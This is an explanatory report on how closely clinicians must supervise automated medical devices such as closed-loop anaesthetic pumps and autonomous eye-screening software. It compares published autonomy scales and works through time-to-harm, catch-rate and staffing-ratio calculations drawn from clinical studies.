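# Human supervision of automated medical devices: how much physician presence is needed

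## Automated medical devices and the degrees of human supervision

An automated medical device takes over part of a patient's care from a clinician, such as taking measurements, choosing a dose, giving a drug or diagnosing a disease. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, defines autonomous devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. Its examples include insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery and implanted heart devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms.

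Hospitals want such machines because they don't tire and can work in places that have no specialist. Agler adds that self-adjusting ventilators could let staff look after more patients in a pandemic. Much of the gain comes from people doing less, so anyone who installs one of these machines must decide how closely someone should still watch it.

Two examples illustrate most of the range of automated medical devices. In an operating theatre, a pump gives an anaesthetic and automatically adjusts the dose based on the patient's monitored signs. In a family doctor's office, a camera photographs the back of a diabetic patient's eye, and software reports whether the photograph shows disease.

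### Pumps that dose and software that diagnoses

Engineers call a machine open-loop when it carries out a setting without measuring the effect. Once a nurse sets an ordinary infusion pump to five millilitres an hour, it runs at that rate whether the patient is awake, asleep or no longer breathing. A person has to check the patient and correct the rate if needed.

A closed-loop device measures the patient and adjusts its own drug delivery or treatment in response. In anaesthesia, a sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target that the anaesthetist chose, and the pump speeds up or slows down. The sensor then measures the patient's response, and the cycle repeats without anyone pressing a button. If the sensor slips and falsely indicates that the patient is waking up, the pump can increase the dose before anyone checks the reading. With an open-loop pump, the reading would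 go to a person first, who might look at the patient and notice that nothing had changed.

Designers therefore give these machines a fallback, such as stopping the drug or returning to manual control, for when the device loses a sensor or detects a fault. The fallback is often safe only if a person is nearby. If an anaesthetic pump stops during an operation, someone has to take over before the patient wakes.

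A different distinction applies to diagnostic software, which can be assistive or autonomous. Assistive software marks a suspicious spot on an image, and a physician reads the image. Autonomous software issues a result that people act on without a clinician first interpreting the same data. A physician may still decide what to do about the result, possibly without ever opening the image.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that such a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. If a test that scores 90% on both screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it flags 90 of the diseased patients and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. If the clinic sends every flagged patient to a specialist, a human examines 180 people and can correct the false alarms. In the autonomous arrangement, nobody looks at the other 820 patients, who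 include all 10 that the test missed. A physician in the assistive arrangement reads all 1,000 photographs and so at least has a chance to find those 10.

### The supervision levels

A supervision level states how close the responsible person is to the machine's use. There are six, from the closest to the most distant.

| Supervision level | Who acts | Who can stop the machine | When a human first sees the result |
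|---|---|---|---|
| Directing each step | The clinician decides, and the machine carries out each command | The clinician, by withholding the next command | Before the machine acts |
| In the room | The machine, within limits the clinician set | The clinician, within seconds if watching | As it happens |
| Immediately available | The machine, often with a nurse or technician beside it | Staff at the bedside at once; the responsible clinician after walking there | When an alarm sounds or a colleague calls |
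| Remote | The machine | The distant clinician, if the link carries a stop control; otherwise someone beside the patient | On a screen elsewhere, live or with a delay |
| Reviewing afterwards | The machine | No supervisor during the act; the reviewer can only halt later doses or recall the patient | Hours to weeks later, in a log or a sample of cases |
| Absent | The machine | The patient, or the device's own fallback | Possibly never, unless an injury draws attention |

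Here, "immediately available" means on site and free to respond to an emergency, though not in the room. An anaesthetist managing another patient's airway next door doesn't qualify because she isn't free to respond.

The level of supervision describes how close the responsible person is, though other people may be closer. For example, a nurse can sit beside a sedation pump while the physician responsible for it is down the corridor. The level can also change during a single treatment. If a case falls outside set limits, the machine passes it to a human, which moves the patient from "absent" or "remote" to a closer level of supervision. This is called escalation. It only works when the machine detects that a case is unusual, so a mistake made with high confidence stays within the limits and does not trigger it.

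Closer supervision keeps a physician away from other patients, so it isn't always better. Whether a given level of supervision is close enough depends on the time to harm and the catch rate. Time to harm is the interval between a machine's error and the point when injury can no longer be prevented. Catch rate is the share of errors that the supervisor notices and corrects before harm. An overdose that stops a patient's breathing can injure the brain within minutes, so a physician who reads the log the next morning can protect only later patients. A missed case of diabetic eye disease usually leaves weeks or months to act, so a reviewer who rereads the photographs every week could still save the patient's sight.

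### Responsibility, presence and checking

When a hospital says that a physician "supervises" a machine, it may mean that she is legally responsible for what the machine does, that she is physically near it, or that she is checking its output against other evidence. Often only some of these are true, though people tend to assume that they go together.

A physician who prescribes an automated insulin pump can remain responsible for that prescription while she and the patient are both asleep in different towns. An anaesthetist can sit a metre from a pump for three hours while he writes notes and answers the telephone, which is presence with very little checking. A specialist two hundred kilometres away who opens every eye photograph before the result goes out is checking thoroughly and has never been in the building. (Billing and licensing rules draw lines of their own, mostly around responsibility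 and presence, which are easier to document.)

Supervisors catch errors only by checking. Responsibility can motivate someone to check, and presence can make it possible to check in time, but neither guarantees it. Two of the reasons are automation bias and the vigilance decrement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, instead of checking other evidence. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare events the longer they watch, which makes a reliable machine hard to supervise because its errors are rare. Agler lists automation bias among the risks of autonomous devices, along with a loss of situational awareness, meaning that a clinician who handles the device less may lose track of what the patient and the device are doing. All three problems can lower the share of errors a supervisor catches, even if the supervisor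 never leaves the room.

The review *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes a similar separation for medical robots. It recommends describing a system along four dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its AI can recommend or explain; how far the workflow runs without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and stays accountable. It argues that a single autonomy label hides these differences. That seems right, though the fourth dimension still combines approval, override and accountability, and an approval can be anything from a careful second reading to a click.

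### How the published scales sort machines

Several bodies have published scales of autonomy, but they designed these scales for other purposes, so a device's level on a scale may not indicate how much supervision it needs.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the codes US physicians use to report their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies software by its output. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving an index or score or drawing a conclusion; a physician or other qualified professional must interpret the data and write the report. Augmentative software derives new values, such as a risk score or a classification, but does not interpret them independently. Autonomous software derives such values and interprets them without a professional's concurrent involvement.

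The AMA divides the autonomous category into three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a professional must judge whether to carry it out. At Level II the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for instance through an alert. At Level III the software starts treatment itself and continues unless a professional intervenes, and a physician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions. The anaesthetic pump appears to fit Level III. AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), which has the earlier wording, gives retinal imaging as its example of the autonomous category as a whole. The eye software fits Level I if it recommends a referral and a physician decides whether to make it. The AMA's term "autonomous" therefore covers both software whose every recommendation is reviewed by a physician and a machine that doses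 patients unless a professional intervenes.

This scale is in use, so small changes to its wording can matter. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one AI-classified code when the panel first took up the taxonomy in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43. The 2025 text required a physician's interpretation and report for all augmentative software. The revised text keeps that blanket requirement only for assistive software. A physician's work on an augmentative score is now typically expected to be part of another service, such as an ordinary consultation.

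Of the three scales here, the AMA's comes closest to describing supervision, because its levels are defined by who must act and who can object. The scale doesn't specify where that person is, so a Level III pump stays at Level III whether its physician is at the bedside or on another continent. It also doesn't specify how long a "reasonable opportunity" is. Ten seconds might be ample for someone watching the screen but too short for someone in the car park.

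A working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, adopted an existing definition of autonomy, hoping it would help distinguish medical robots from other electrical equipment. Under this definition, an autonomous machine does its job based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. Autonomy alone couldn't distinguish robots, because plenty of ordinary equipment already had some. The resulting technical report, IEC (2017), covers any electrical medical equipment with a "degree of autonomy". Its worked examples range from a powered leg exoskeleton to the automated external defibrillator, which analyses a heart rhythm and advises or delivers a shock.

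The IEC approach divides a machine's work into four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises as monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. Either a person or the machine can perform each function. An ordinary infusion pump only executes. A pump that monitors the patient and proposes a new rate for a nurse to confirm takes over monitoring and generating options, while the nurse still makes the selection. The closed-loop anaesthetic pump performs all four, but a human sets its target. The eye software analyses the photograph, generates possible findings and selects one, but a person has to act on it.

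This scale is the most informative for an engineer because it shows exactly which tasks people no longer do. It is less useful for planning a rota, since the degree of autonomy describes the equipment and doesn't change with the number of staff present. IEC does address the operator's reaction time and ability to detect the machine's errors, but in separate clauses on usability, not in the grading itself. The document is also guidance for manufacturers. IEC notes that more autonomy can change an operator's role from hands-on to supervisory, but leaves hospitals to work out whether their staff can do the new job.

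### The FDA's two-axis risk grid

The newest scale comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency released as a request for comment on August 18, 2026. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and doesn't address whether current law would permit the approaches it discusses. Comments close on October 19, 2026. The paper covers only devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. This excludes closed-loop pumps that run on conventional control algorithms and eye software that only sorts photographs into classes. The grid is still useful for these devices, but only as an analogy.

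The grid's two axes are the device's activity and the consequences of relying on a wrong output, which range from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) names four steps along the activity axis: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. For example, a device that scores the risk of future heart disease is non-directive, and one that tells a patient with chest pain to go to the emergency department is action-directing.

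The second axis is a real advance on the AMA and IEC scales, as the paper's examples show. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, gives the fullest account of them in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose, ranks high even though the software only supplies information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat with no human involved ranks below software that independently starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke. The software acts independently in both cases, but they rank differently because the consequences of an error differ.

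Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats the difference between informing and directing as a continuum. An output can become more directive as it grows more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not undo that. A chat can start with general facts and end in instructions. The FDA also asks about escalation errors, which delay treatment when too few patients are sent to urgent care and burden everyone when too many are.

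The law firm WSGR points out that the same output may also carry a different risk depending on whether it goes to a patient or a professional, or to a generalist or a specialist. A measurement may count as non-directive and still be dangerous if its user can't tell that it's wrong. This is the closest part of the grid to the catch rate, but it covers only whether the user could spot the error, not whether they usually do.

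The discussion paper leaves large gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it isn't clear how the grid maps onto the three existing risk classes for devices. The FDA suggests that the required evidence could grow with a device's risk and offers ideas for testing and monitoring, but it doesn't say how much evidence each region of the grid would need. A single label, action under a professional's supervision, also covers both a physician at the bedside and one who looks in by video, which is a problem for anyone setting a supervision level.

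The activity axis also rests on an assumption that may not hold, that supervisors catch the machine's errors. Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, as a function moves towards full autonomy, oversight falls and the probability of harm from wrong outputs rises. That follows if the supervisor was catching errors, but removing a supervisor who was approving them changes little. The IEC lists a lower overall level of risk among the possible reasons for giving equipment more autonomy. Either could be right about a particular device, depending on how often the machine errs and how many of its errors the supervisor catches.

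### Why the scales need a clock

None of the three scales grades a machine by how fast its errors do harm. An anaesthetic overdose, a wrong basal insulin dose taken at bedtime, and a missed case of sight-threatening eye disease could all reasonably be rated near the severe end of the FDA's axis. But there are only minutes to correct the overdose, perhaps a night to correct the insulin dose, and weeks or months to catch the eye disease. A sensible supervisor would stand next to the first patient, arrange an alarm for the second and schedule a review for the third.

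People who work on automation know about the problem. Two weeks before the discussion paper appeared, Agler listed first among the new risks that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. An older general scale, the ten levels of automation associated with Sheridan, also addresses it. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes the levels as running from full control by the user to a machine that acts without informing anyone. At Level 6, the user has a set time to veto the machine's choice. The software provides this veto period, but it protects the patient only if the supervisor can notice the error, understand it and respond in time, and the scale doesn't measure whether they can.

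A recent proposal, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, comes closer to what a supervisor needs to know by including the reversibility of a failure. The assessor weighs this alongside the failure's potential clinical impact, the machine's authority to act, and the form of human oversight it requires. A supervisor also needs to know how long the failure stays reversible. Staff can often reverse a sedative overdose completely in the first few minutes, but an hour later they may be treating a brain injury.

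## Working out how near a supervisor must be and how many patients one can cover

A supervisor protects a patient from a machine's error only if the rescue is finished before the injury becomes permanent. An alarm or a person has to detect the error. Someone has to recognise what it means, then get to the patient, or to a control that works from where they are. Finally, the corrective action has to take effect. The time test adds these up:

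detection + recognition + travel + corrective action < time to harm

Response time starts at the error, which may occur well before the alarm. A hospital that reports only that its staff reach the bedside within two minutes of an alarm has left out detection, which may take the longest. The calculation must also allow for worse-than-average conditions, such as a slow lift, a doctor who is scrubbed in, or a patient who deteriorates faster than most, because an arrangement that passes on average values can still fail for a large share of patients.

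### A patient who stops breathing under propofol

Propofol is a sedative and anaesthetic given into a vein, and too much of it stops the patient breathing. How long the patient can then go without help depends mainly on how much oxygen is in the lungs, and can be estimated from textbook figures. After an ordinary breath out, an adult's lungs hold about 2.5 litres of gas. If the patient has been breathing room air, about 14% of that is oxygen, or 350 millilitres, and a resting body uses roughly 250 millilitres a minute. The blood's oxygen level falls below the safe range before the lungs run out of oxygen, so the patient has about a minute. If the patient has first breathed pure oxygen for several minutes (pre-oxygenation), nearly 90% of the gas is oxygen, or about 2.2 litres, which lasts eight or nine minutes.

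Measurements fit this fairly well. In *Preoxygenation with high-flow nasal oxygen at various flow rates*, a randomised trial in patients having planned surgery, the median time from the last breath until blood oxygen saturation fell to 93% was between 472 and 523 seconds, depending on the flow. The shortest time was 297 seconds. *Photoplethysmography respiratory rate monitoring in patients receiving procedural sedation and analgesia* found much shorter times in about 28 patients sedated for endoscopy of the upper gut. When an apnoea (a pause in breathing) led to low oxygen, it took a median of 40 seconds. Sedated patients often breathe shallowly before an apnoea, which may be why they had so little oxygen in reserve.

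Lasting brain damage begins some minutes after oxygen falls. The number of minutes varies with the patient's heart and general health, and nobody can test it on volunteers. It's prudent to treat the fall in oxygen as the deadline and keep the remaining minutes for problems with the rescue.

Suppose a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, sounds an alarm after 20 seconds without a breath. A clinician in the room takes 10 seconds to understand the alarm, 5 to reach the patient's head and 20 to lift the jaw and start giving breaths with a mask. The total is 55 seconds, just under the minute available for a patient on room air. A physician who is immediately available (on site and free to come) might need 90 seconds instead of 5 to reach the patient, for a total of 140. She would be much too late for the patient on room air, but would have more than two minutes to spare even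 for the patient whose oxygen level fell fastest in the pre-oxygenation trial.

Those two minutes don't apply to everyone. *Personalizing Peri-Intubation Oxygenation in Patients at Risk of Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure*, a review, gives mean times for saturation to drop below 90% once ventilation stops: 382 seconds in adolescents, 160 in children and 97 in newborns. A rescue that takes 140 seconds leaves the average child 20 seconds and comes too late for the average newborn. Ordinary oxygen through nasal prongs also fills the lungs less thoroughly than pre-oxygenation does, so many sedated adults have somewhere between one and eight minutes.

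The choice of monitor can matter more than how long the supervisor takes to walk to the patient. A pulse oximeter, the clip on the finger, measures the blood's oxygen. In a pre-oxygenated patient who has stopped breathing, it can read close to normal for most of the eight minutes and sound its alarm only near the end. Extra oxygen therefore gives the supervisor more time to respond only if something else detects that the patient has stopped breathing.

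*The effect of capnography on the incidence of hypoxia during sedation* compared capnograph monitoring with standard monitoring in 225 mildly obese patients having endoscopy. Oxygen saturation fell below 90% for at least ten seconds in 13.4% of the capnograph group and 30.1% of the standard group. The rates of severe episodes, at 85% or lower, were 5.4% and 14.2%. Nothing in the design put staff closer to patients in either group, so the improvement probably came from earlier warning. Staff also intervened more often with the capnograph, in 86% of patients against 30% with standard monitoring.

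Even a capnograph does not warn of every fall in oxygen. In the smaller endoscopy study, it registered an apnoea before only 14 of the 42 episodes of low oxygen. Before 64% of the episodes, it still showed eight or more breaths a minute, which would not set off the alarm at many settings. Someone watching the patient's chest and listening to the airway might notice shallow or obstructed breaths that a rate alarm misses. This is the strongest argument for having a trained person in the room, and it applies whether or not that person is a physician.

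Many apnoeas do resolve without help. In that study, only 14 of 67 led to low oxygen, although staff may have cut some of the others short. *Occurrence of Cortical Arousal at Recovery from Respiratory Disturbances* found that obstructive apnoeas under propofol recurred but ended on their own. But it also warns that higher doses can suppress arousal enough to prolong an apnoea until oxygen is critically low. An overdose is the error to fear from a pump, so the patient's own recovery is least dependable when the pump is at fault.

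Considering only how quickly help must arrive, a patient without a large oxygen reserve needs someone in the room who can open an airway. A nurse can fill this role if trained and authorized to act before the physician arrives. The responsible physician can be outside the room but immediately available for whatever the nurse cannot do.

### An insulin overdose and a missed eye disease

Insulin under the skin works over hours, so the calculation is very different. If an automated pump's glucose sensor reads falsely high at bedtime, the pump can give too much insulin. Stopping the pump doesn't help much, because nobody can remove the insulin already under the skin. The corrective action is to give sugar, or to inject the hormone glucagon if the patient can't swallow.

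Suppose a low-glucose alarm sounds after an hour, the patient takes 15 minutes to wake and understand it, and sugar takes another 15 to work. If dangerously low glucose would take two hours to develop, this 90-minute response is fast enough without a physician. A physician watching remotely could do little more than telephone, since she couldn't give the patient sugar. But the false reading that caused the overdose may also keep the alarm from sounding, and then there is no limit on how long detection could take. A second sensor or a partner in the house helps this patient more than a remote physician does.

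Missed diabetic eye disease progresses even more slowly. If a specialist rereads each week's photographs, an error takes up to 7 days to detect and 3 to confirm. Recalling the patient takes another 21 days and arranging treatment 14, for a total of up to 45 days. Most patients with treatable disease have months to get treatment, so reviewing the photographs afterwards is sufficient supervision. A few have fragile new vessels that could bleed within weeks, and the clinic would need a faster process for them.

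| Case | Detection | Recognition | Travel or recall | Action | Total | Time to harm used | Most distant level that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apnoea, room air | 20 s | 10 s | 5 s | 20 s | 55 s | About 60 s | In the room |
| Apnoea, pre-oxygenated adult | 20 s | 10 s | 90 s | 20 s | 140 s | 297 s (quickest patient in the trial) | Immediately available |
| Insulin overdose at bedtime | 60 min | 15 min | None | 15 min | 90 min | About 2 h | Physician absent, if the patient or a companion can act |
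| Missed retinal disease | 7 days | 3 days | 21 days | 14 days | 45 days | Months | Reviewing afterwards |

Apart from the trial's 297 seconds, these are planning assumptions, and a hospital should replace them with its own timings.

The eye example also depends on the specialist rereading every photograph. If she rereads a random 5%, any disease the software misses in the other 95% of patients must wait to be caught at their next routine screening, perhaps a year away. Sampling can reveal that the software has started to miss disease, which protects future patients, but it does very little for a patient whose photograph she doesn't reread.

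### Estimating how many injuries get through

Passing the time test means that a rescue is possible. How often it happens is the catch rate, and the injuries that remain follow from a short formula:

harms per 1,000 uses = 1,000 × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance that an uncaught error injures

In a hypothetical example, a machine makes a serious error in 2% of uses, and each uncaught error has a 10% chance of injuring the patient. In 1,000 uses, it makes 20 serious errors.

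| Catch rate | Errors that get through | Harms per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0%, no supervisor | 20 | 2.0 |

A manufacturer or hospital that assumes supervisors catch 95% of faults will forecast one injury in 10,000 uses. If someone then measures the catch rate, by planting faults in a simulator or wrong results among real ones, and finds it is 50%, the forecast for the same machine rises to ten injuries in 10,000 uses.

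The same table can make supervision look more valuable than it is. With an assumed catch rate of 95%, the supervisor prevents 1.9 injuries per 1,000 uses; at the measured rate of 50%, she prevents 1.0. That might still be well worth her salary, but other ways of spending the money now compare more favorably. Halving the machine's error rate would prevent another 0.5 injuries per 1,000 uses, and so would an alarm that raised the catch rate from 50% to 75%, though neither would seem worth buying if the catch rate were assumed to be 95%.

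A measured rate is uncertain. If a hospital plants 20 errors and staff catch 19, the estimate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to just under 100%. In the example, the injury rate could then be between almost zero and 0.5 per 1,000 uses. Staff would have to catch about 60 planted errors in a row before the hospital could be reasonably confident that the true rate is 95% or better.

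The terms also affect one another. Suppose an update halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, but supervisors relax because they see fewer errors, and their catch rate falls from 50% to 20%. Harms drop only from 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 uses, a much smaller improvement than the manufacturer's figures would suggest. The chance of injury may also change, because supervisors probably catch the glaring errors first, and those that remain could be milder or just look more plausible.

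The formula leaves out the harm supervisors do when they override a machine that was right. In the capnography trial, staff intervened almost three times as often with the extra monitor, without a clear increase in other complications such as slow heart rate or low blood pressure. This is slightly reassuring, but with only 225 patients, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

Distance can lower the catch rate because the supervisor must reach the patient before an error causes harm. If a supervisor would notice 60% of errors but can reach the patient in time for only half of those, the catch rate is 30%. If the harm would occur before the supervisor could walk to the patient, the catch rate is zero, however attentive the supervisor is.

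### How many patients one supervisor can cover

A supervisor with several patients can pass the time test for each of them separately and still fail when two need her at once. Suppose that each patient needs her 5% of the time, or three minutes in every hour, at moments unrelated to the others' needs. The chance that two or more of *n* patients need her at a given moment is

1 − 0.95ⁿ − *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

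The second term is the chance that no patient needs the supervisor, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. With four patients, two or more need her at once 1.4% of the time, or about seven minutes of an eight-hour day. With ten patients, this rises to 8.6%, or 41 minutes.

When a given patient needs help, the chance that at least one of the others needs it too is 14% with four patients and 37% with ten. The choice of ratio should rest on this chance, because it describes the moments when supervision matters. The earlier percentages sound tolerable partly because they include all the time when no patient needs help.

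The danger when two patients need the supervisor at once depends on how soon a delay would harm them. A specialist reviewing eye photographs for ten clinics can put one urgent case aside for an hour while she deals with another. For sedated patients, the wait adds to the travel time, and the earlier example left only 157 seconds to spare for the pre-oxygenated adult who would come to harm soonest. If the first patient keeps the physician for five minutes, the physician will reach a second patient like this too late. A second clinician who can step in removes most of this risk, so two supervisors sharing eight patients are safer than two with four each, provided that either can take over from the other.

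Patients' needs are often related, so a calculation that treats them as independent underestimates how often many patients need help at once. If ten pumps rely on one hospital network and it fails, all ten may go to their fallback together. Suppose the network is down for one hour in every thousand, and each failure calls the supervisor to every bed. All ten patients then need help at once one-thousandth of the time, whereas the independent calculation gives about one ten-trillionth. A faulty software update, a power cut or a bad batch of sensors could have the same effect. The pandemic ward that Agler gives as a reason for automation is a hard case because many patients may deteriorate together while staff are off sick.

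Timetables can also make patients' riskiest periods overlap. In the endoscopy sedation study, 37 of the 42 episodes of low oxygen came in the first ten minutes. Therefore, if a physician covers four rooms that all start at nine o'clock, the riskiest minutes in all four coincide. Starting the rooms a quarter of an hour apart would separate most of them.

### What operating theatres show about ratios

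Anaesthesia has the best data on sharing a supervisor between patients. In the usual American care team, a nurse anaesthetist or trainee stays with each patient, and a physician, called an anaesthesiologist, moves between rooms. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, used a year of records covering 15,656 cases in 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They identified the parts of each anaesthetic that required an anaesthesiologist to be present, such as putting the patient to sleep, waking the patient and treating prolonged low oxygen. They then calculated whether a given number of anaesthesiologists could have covered all of these parts when they overlapped.

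There were too few anaesthesiologists for at least one five-minute stretch on 35% of days with one for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three. The peak came at or before eight in the morning, when most rooms were starting their first case. These first cases each needed an anaesthesiologist for an average of 22 minutes.

The shared-cause problem appears in these records. If each of the 24 rooms had needed an anaesthesiologist a fifth of the time, at unrelated moments, 12 anaesthesiologists free to go to any room would have been too few for only about eight seconds in a ten-hour day. The shortages arose because the rooms started at the same time. When Epstein and Dexter left out the early-morning demands and the lunch breaks, the share of days with a shortage at one anaesthesiologist to three rooms fell from 99% to 14%. It rose to 62% when they put the breaks back in.

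Epstein and Dexter called a shortage a "lapse", and the word caused a dispute. Abouleish and Stead objected in a letter to the journal that the study had found "overlaps" rather than lapses, because it did not examine what the anaesthesiologists actually did. They wrote that, in practice, a team may delay a case until someone is free. In a second letter, officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists complained that the study's definitions required the physician to be in the room for too long and treated two different events as the same, a short wait before an operation starts and an absence while a patient is in danger. Epstein and Dexter replied that the useful result was the time of day when waiting was most likely, and the factors that affect it most.

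The critics are right that a modelled shortage isn't an injury. They may also be right about the definitions, though other choices in the study lowered the count by leaving out shortages under five minutes and assuming that any anaesthesiologist could take over any case. For machines, the society's distinction is the most useful part of the argument. Abnormal vital signs made up only about 15% of the critical minutes, and most of the rest was planned work, some of which a team can postpone. A team can't postpone its response to a pump that gives an overdose, so a hospital that sets its ratio by how smoothly planned work runs still has to consider whether that ratio is adequate for emergencies.

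*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of whether patients are harmed when an anaesthesiologist supervises more operations at once. It used records of major inpatient surgery, excluding heart operations, at 23 US hospitals from 2010 to 2017. Burns and colleagues used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each was covering on average during a patient's surgery. They then matched patients on recorded features of the patient, the operation and the hospital, and analysed 578,815 of them. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

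| Overlapping operations per anaesthesiologist | Patients | Adjusted rate of death or major complication | Odds ratio against "more than 1, up to 2" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Reference |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.69 percentage points, or one additional patient with a bad outcome in about 145. The difference between the middle and bottom rows is also statistically clear, with an odds ratio of 1.10 in the 2 Minute Medicine summary, *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*. However, the study excluded operations in which trainee doctors had more than a minor part, according to the same summary.

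If thin supervision does harm, one would expect a rise at each step, but the same pattern might appear if hospitals that stretch their anaesthesiologists are also short of other resources. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, and the complications include infections, which an anaesthesiologist's absence for a few minutes seems unlikely to cause. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that the finding needs replication. In 2023, *JAMA Surgery* printed three letters about the study under the title *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome*, from Dutton, Tsai and Hudson; Hermanides, Schober and Avis; and Niño, Raffán and Madrid, along with a reply by Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour.

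Taken at face value, the study supports keeping ratios at or below one to two for major surgery, if a hospital can afford it. It doesn't give a ratio for automated pumps. In an American care team, a trained person who can open an airway at once stays with the patient while the anaesthesiologist is elsewhere. The same ratio could be far more dangerous if a machine replaces that person, but it might be safer than before if the machine only assists them.

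### Supervising from another building

Remote intensive care is the closest large-scale test of supervision at a distance. Specialist doctors and nurses in a control room follow patients' monitors and records, often in several hospitals, and speak to bedside staff by video or telephone. Evidence that this reduces deaths is mixed. Lilly and colleagues (2011) introduced such a programme step by step in seven intensive care units of one American medical centre, and the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 13.6% to 11.8%. Thomas and colleagues (2009) compared six units in five hospitals before and after remote monitoring began, and found no significant fall in deaths after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

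One difference between the studies may be how much the remote team was allowed to do. In the Thomas study, the local doctors let it act only in life-threatening emergencies for about two-thirds of patients. The programme that Lilly and colleagues studied also reorganised bedside care, with closer checks that patients received standard preventive treatment, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the cameras. The TELESCOPE trial (2024) randomised 30 intensive care units in Brazil and gave half of them daily rounds led by a remote specialist, but patients' stays in intensive care were no shorter. Because the trial tested once-a-day advice, it provides little evidence about continuous monitoring.

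None of these studies measured how often a remote supervisor catches a machine's error, so remote supervision must be judged partly by the time test. Video can help an expert recognize a problem sooner, because she can look at the patient and the trend on the monitor within seconds of an alarm instead of walking down a corridor. She can talk a nurse through a rescue, change an order, or stop the pump if the link lets her control it. With one screen per patient, she may also notice a slow deterioration that staff on a busy ward would miss.

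But a remote physician can't lift a jaw, give breaths with a mask or put a slipped sensor back. Stopping propofol remotely prevents further overdose, but the drug already in the patient can go on suppressing breathing for minutes. If the patient is on room air, a remote physician can't get there in time, so someone at the bedside needs a working headset and the skill to act for her. A patient under a blanket may also look calm on camera while the airway is half blocked, which someone at the bedside would detect by holding a hand in front of the mouth.

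If the network that carries the video also carries the pump's data, one failure can disrupt the machine and cut off its supervisor at the same time. Remote supervision of sedation therefore needs an alarm in the room that works without the network, and a person within a few steps who can keep the patient breathing until the connection returns or a physician arrives.

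## Whether staff notice when a drug-delivery machine goes wrong

A nurse near the patient can help only if she notices a fault, identifies it and knows how to fix it. Each of these steps can fail with closed-loop vasopressor systems, which hold blood pressure at a target by adjusting the rate of a drug that raises it, such as norepinephrine. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known faults into those of the sensor, the control algorithm and the connections between devices.

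### From a bad reading to a wrong dose

During major surgery, a thin tube in an artery often carries the patient's blood pressure to a sensor called a transducer, which has to sit level with the heart. If the transducer hangs on a pole and someone raises the operating table by 27 centimetres, the transducer is too low, and the extra height of fluid in the tube adds about 20 mmHg to the reading. A controller that adjusts norepinephrine to keep the pressure at 70 would then receive a reading of 90 and cut the drug until the display showed 70 again. The patient's real pressure would be about 50, which can injure the kidneys and heart if it lasts.

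An anaesthetist who checked the display every ten seconds would see a pressure exactly on target, and the low-pressure alarm would not sound. The only clues would be that the drug rate had fallen for no clinical reason and that an ordinary arm cuff would give a much lower reading. With a manual pump, the display would have stayed at 90, and the anaesthetist might have wondered why the pressure jumped just as the table went up. The closed loop removed that clue by bringing the displayed pressure back to target. Felippe and colleagues recommend a second source of pressure readings, with an alert when the two disagree.

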